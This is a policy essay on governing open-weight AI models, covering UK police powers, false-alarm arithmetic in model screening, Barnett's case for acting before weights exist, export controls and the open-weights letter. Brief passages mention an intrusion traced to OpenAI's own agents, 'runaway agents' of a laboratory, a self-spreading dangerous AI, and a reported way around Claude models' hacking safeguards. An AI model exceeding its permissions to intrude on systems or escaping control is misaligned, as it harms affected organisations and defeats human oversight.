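AI companies publish threat reports too. In July 2026, OpenAI described a fraud network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate police. Such reports cover only the companies' own services, so they would become less informative if criminals switched to open-weight models.

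People inside a project often know more than any outside observer. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that governments protect employees who speak up and require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles. It also mentions outside audits, staff interviews and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

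Whistleblower protection could work quite well for startups. In a biology company with 20 staff, several people would know what data had gone into a model, although they would need to recognise the danger and know whom to tell. Members of criminal groups may talk in return for money or a shorter sentence. Someone who works alone at home with a downloaded model has no colleagues to report them, and might not be detected through any of the sources described so far.

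### Police powers

Balston mainly recommends that the British government clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use of them becomes routine. He wants the police, policymakers and researchers to prepare the necessary guidance, skills and working relationships now. His evidence suggests there is still some time, since most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models.

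The main law is the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. A UK government paper lists its targeted powers, which include interception, access to communications data and equipment interference (official hacking). Interception gives investigators the content of a message, while communications data shows, for example, who contacted whom and when. Section 61 lets a designated senior officer authorise the collection of communications data only if the officer considers it necessary for one of the listed purposes.

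These powers seem much better suited to hosted models than to private ones. If a suspect uses an inference provider, the police have traffic to examine, and the provider may hold records. If the suspect runs the model at home, the prompts and answers may never leave the building. The police would then have to hack the computer or search the premises, and they would normally need a suspect before doing either.

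Evidence from hacking can also cause problems in court. Computer Weekly's *Why the UK needs to rethink the Investigatory Powers Act* supports the Act's formal procedure for authorising hacking but criticises the lack of protocols for carrying it out safely and reliably. After French police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, many of the resulting British hearings focused on such questions. A prosecution that relied on a model copied from a hacked computer might face similar disputes.

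Civil liberties groups criticise the same law for protecting people too little. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report on how intelligence agencies use AI, concludes that the Act leaves serious gaps that can undermine rights. Clarifying the law could therefore mean narrowing some powers as well as extending others.

### A thousand false alarms for nine dangerous models

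Even a good test has trouble finding something very rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people produce 100,000 modified models a year and that 10 of them are dangerous. An automated screen that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 9 dangerous models and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
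| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Missed or cleared | 1 | about 98,990 |

share of flags that are right = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged models is dangerous, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by about ten thousand to one. For half of the flagged models to be dangerous, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless models.

A thousand false alarms a year is manageable for some purposes. If an expert needed two days to examine each flagged model, examining them all would take about 2,000 working days, or a year's work for nine or ten people. It is reasonable to ask an uploader some questions on the basis of one flag, but raiding a home or sabotaging a server would be indefensible, because the owner would almost always be innocent.

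A second test as accurate as the first would leave about eight dangerous models and ten harmless ones. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a security company's lawful hacking model, for example, would probably set off both.

Other information improves the odds much more. If an informer's tip narrowed the search to 50 models, one of them dangerous, about two in three flags would be right. The screen is therefore more useful for checking existing leads than for finding new ones.

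The example also assumes that every model is screened. If eight of the ten dangerous models stayed on private computers, the screen would catch about two and still produce the same number of false alarms.

### Preemption after release

Until a developer publishes a model, a government can preempt the danger by ordering that one company to delay the release. If the company obeys and nobody has stolen the weights, the danger has not spread. After publication, such an order cannot succeed because, as Özcan and colleagues write, developers cannot recall weights they have released.

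The UK AI Security Institute sees some value in withdrawing a model anyway. Halting downloads slows its spread, and the developer can offer a safer replacement to move people off the old version sooner. The replacement should attract ordinary users, who want the newest model, but someone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to switch.

Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for a model that its developer never released. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves earlier versions along the way. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer might also want to keep a secret copy, and could do so much more easily than an outsider could steal one. If two rival states agreed to delete such a model,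 neither could verify that the other had done it.

The most forceful preemption is of little use for the same reason. Sabotage or an air strike can stop a training run in a known data centre, but destroying one computer that holds a public file changes almost nothing. Barnett cites a RAND report on how governments might respond to a dangerous AI that had spread by itself. The options include shutting down the global internet and nuclear-scale measures such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which disrupt electronics on the ground. He thinks even these might fail, for example because some data centres have shielding.

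Once weights are public, preemption mostly means acting against people who plan to misuse them. The police can arrest someone who is preparing an attack, and a cloud company can close an account. They could infer very little from someone having the model, because nearly everyone who downloaded it would have a lawful reason.

### Barnett's case for acting before the weights exist

*The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four criteria:

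- it can directly cause catastrophic harm
- it can substantially help to develop a system that can
- someone could modify it to cause such harm
- someone could modify it to help develop such a system

Under the last two criteria, a model can count as catastrophically dangerous even if its published version is harmless. Barnett thinks governments that allow any such model to be developed or released may no longer be able to choose restraint.

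His reason is that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments could find the large clusters and prohibit dangerous training there, while letting people keep using existing models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a dangerous model anyway, governments would have to watch its developer to make sure nobody used or copied it. If the weights then became public, through release or theft, governments would have to find and monitor every small cluster able to run them. A public model that could do AI research would also undermine restrictions on such research, because anyone could use it to look for methods that need less compute.

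Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
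| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence |

The ratings are his judgements, and he gives no probabilities, but they still make a good argument about priorities. A government can rebuild trust with a rival or repair a monitoring system, but it can't take back a model once the weights are public, so it should take more care to avoid a mistake about release than most other mistakes.

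Several of his proposals concern hardware. Governments should find out where advanced chips are, act against smuggling, and require the next generation of chips to report their location securely in order to work. They should keep chip production concentrated in a few places, because tracking new chips is much easier than finding ones already sold. They should also limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access, so that the chips stay in large data centres that officials can track.

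The preference for cloud access would partly close the route that Balston describes, in which a group buys eight chips and disappears from view. A startup would still get computing power, but from a cloud company that knew who it was. The proposal would not affect chips already in private hands, and some desktop computers can run fairly capable models. Barnett accepts that limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

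The definition is hard to apply. Nobody could have said in July 2024 what Llama 3.1 405B would be able to do after a year of new techniques, and a regulator who had to rule out every dangerous modification might never approve anything. Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He concludes that they should act early, and he expects his proposals to impose relatively little burden today. Someone who thinks a catastrophe from such models is unlikely could accept the same uncertainty and draw the opposite conclusion, because restrictions would certainly burden people who have done nothing wrong.

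### Four points of intervention

Governments can intervene before training, when a developer decides whether to publish, in the market for chips and cloud services, or in society's defences.

| Point of intervention | Whom a government must reach | Effect on models already public | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A few large developers | None | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
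| Decision to release | Every publisher of a strong model | None | Some publishers are abroad |
| Chips and cloud services | Chip makers, sellers, cloud companies | Makes large-scale use harder | Privately owned hardware |
| Society's defences | Software companies, hospitals, public authorities | Reduces the harm from all of them | Time and money |

The decision to release seems the best of these for future models, because testers can examine the finished model while its weights are still in one place. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with filtering the training data. In such an audit, outside testers get the weights, so they can try to fine-tune the model for harm, which they can't do just by sending it questions. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with users whose identity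 they have checked, and watch what happens before they publish the weights.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) summarises a plan from Anthropic for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently powerful models, tighter export controls on chips and action against large-scale copying of models. The firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but objects that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. It wants institutions to adapt to a world where powerful AI tools are widely available.

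Of the four, only better defences still help against someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own hardware, because they don't depend on finding the attacker. A hospital with updated software is safer whether an attack comes from a private individual in another country, a criminal group or a large laboratory's runaway agents. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes a similar point about countries that don't control the models their citizens use. It argues that Europe should build the capacity to manage misuse of such models while reducing its dependence on foreign technology.

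### Export controls on models

In 2026, the United States placed export controls on two AI models, as it does on advanced chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Lawfare reports that officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and that the country had never before applied such controls to an AI model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The controls lasted until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey.

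The order took effect at once because the models were closed and one company could turn them off. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which businesses anywhere could download. The order didn't cause the release, which Z.ai must have prepared well in advance, but the timing shows how little a government gains by withholding one country's models while another country's companies publish theirs.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A public file is a poor chokepoint. An article in Just Security adds that controlling open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, which would end the open access that defines such models. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse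 within the United States, since that requires no export.

Chips are a better point of control, but the evidence on how much controlling them achieves is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models. Another article in Just Security says only that such controls may provide extra time. A few extra months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix software or improve public health, but they would help little with a model that people had already downloaded.

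CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers in Congress proposed a different remedy, a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models. A developer could provide one for a service it runs itself, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed. It is hard to see how one could stop a copy on a disconnected computer whose owner can change the model.

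### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a joint letter against premature restrictions, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open-weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reported 25 signatories that day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and OpenAI, and CBS News later reported more than 70. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia makes the chips on which people run these models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. But Anthropic's interest in the opposite outcome is at least as great, and the arguments deserve an answer whoever makes them.

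According to Xinhua, the signatories' letter acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of the weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argued that a ban would still be the wrong response.

Its best argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. CNA reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model when the guardrails of closed models hindered its investigation in July. Developers of closed models could solve part of this problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. But they would have to decide who counts as a defender, probably during an emergency, and might leave out a small hospital's only technician.

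The letter also warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The incidents of 2026 support this, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. For example, because one company controlled the affected models, one government's order of 12 June cut off users in allied countries for almost three weeks.

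A third claim, that open models make it easier to develop safeguards, is more doubtful. Dario Amodei replied that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Outside researchers have learned a lot from open weights, including how well filtering a model's training data helps it resist tampering. But a developer can add a new safeguard for every user of a closed service on the same day. People who have downloaded an open model get the safeguard only if they choose to install it, and the people who most need restraining won't install it.

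Smaller companies also worry about concentration of power. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* describes a separate letter from more than 200 startups, which warned that restricting foreign models could weaken startups and create a monopoly among the AI giants. If powerful AI is dangerous in a criminal's hands, it may also be dangerous in those of three companies or one government. Open weights give other people a way to resist that concentration, though the largest companies would still have far more chips.

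Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues most directly against restricting access as a safety measure. He says that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere. People then obtain models informally, rent computing abroad or buy smuggled chips, and officials see less than before. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in about seven months, and a survey in which 69% of 302 security managers suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

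This evidence supports only part of his conclusion. The survey covers office workers who use public chatbots against company rules, and criminals were hiding before any restriction. But criminals would be harder to find if thousands of law-abiding researchers also hid their work. A smaller share of hidden projects would then be dangerous, so the police could no longer treat secrecy as a sign that something was wrong.

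Gomes would keep weights available and put the safeguards into the chips. A chip could keep a secure record of the training it performs or block large jobs that nobody has verified. He recognises that older chips lack such features and that civil liberties would need protection. Barnett also wants better monitoring in chips, but the two disagree about who should own the hardware. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the right kind of chip. He also cites research that puts the United States' share of the world's performance in large AI clusters at about three-quarters. With cloud access instead of their own chips, most countries would depend on foreign companies that could cut them off.

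### Monitoring everyone who owns a capable computer

To find the projects every other source misses, a government would have to monitor private computers. It could require monitoring software on every machine that can run a strong model, or chips that report their activity. Owners of such machines include video editors, game developers, scientists and people who want a private assistant.

False alarms are a bigger problem at this scale than in the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million people own a capable computer, that 10 of them are working on something dangerous, and that the screen is as accurate as before. It would find nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 100,000 people. The authorities could not investigate them all carefully, so they would either ignore most of the flags or treat many innocent people as suspects.

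Monitoring how people use a model also reveals much more about their private lives than monitoring how companies train one. Ansari notes that checking individual requests directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and marriages. A lawyer may run a model at home to keep a client's documents off other people's servers.

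Compulsory access could also create new security problems. In June 2026, the British government planned to regulate images on people's devices. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Tech image ban will be exploited by bad actors* quotes Matthew Lesh, a fellow of that free-market think tank, who predicted that criminal hackers or authoritarian governments would exploit device scanning. He was not discussing AI models, but the same objection applies to software that can inspect every powerful computer in a country, because it would be an excellent target for the attackers it was meant to catch.

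Governments may also use such powers in secret. Big Brother Watch's *court rules UK government can no longer hide Apple encryption order* responds to a tribunal ruling that made the British government confirm it had ordered Apple to break encryption for users in the country. The group campaigns against surveillance and describes the order in strong terms, but it did take a court to end the secrecy. People required to have a monitor on their own computer could not easily tell if its purpose had changed.

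A warrant against a named suspect avoids most of these problems because a judge or other independent official can weigh the evidence first. The police would still miss anyone they had no reason to suspect. Searching everyone might be defensible if a single home computer could cause a pandemic, but no evidence so far shows that one can.
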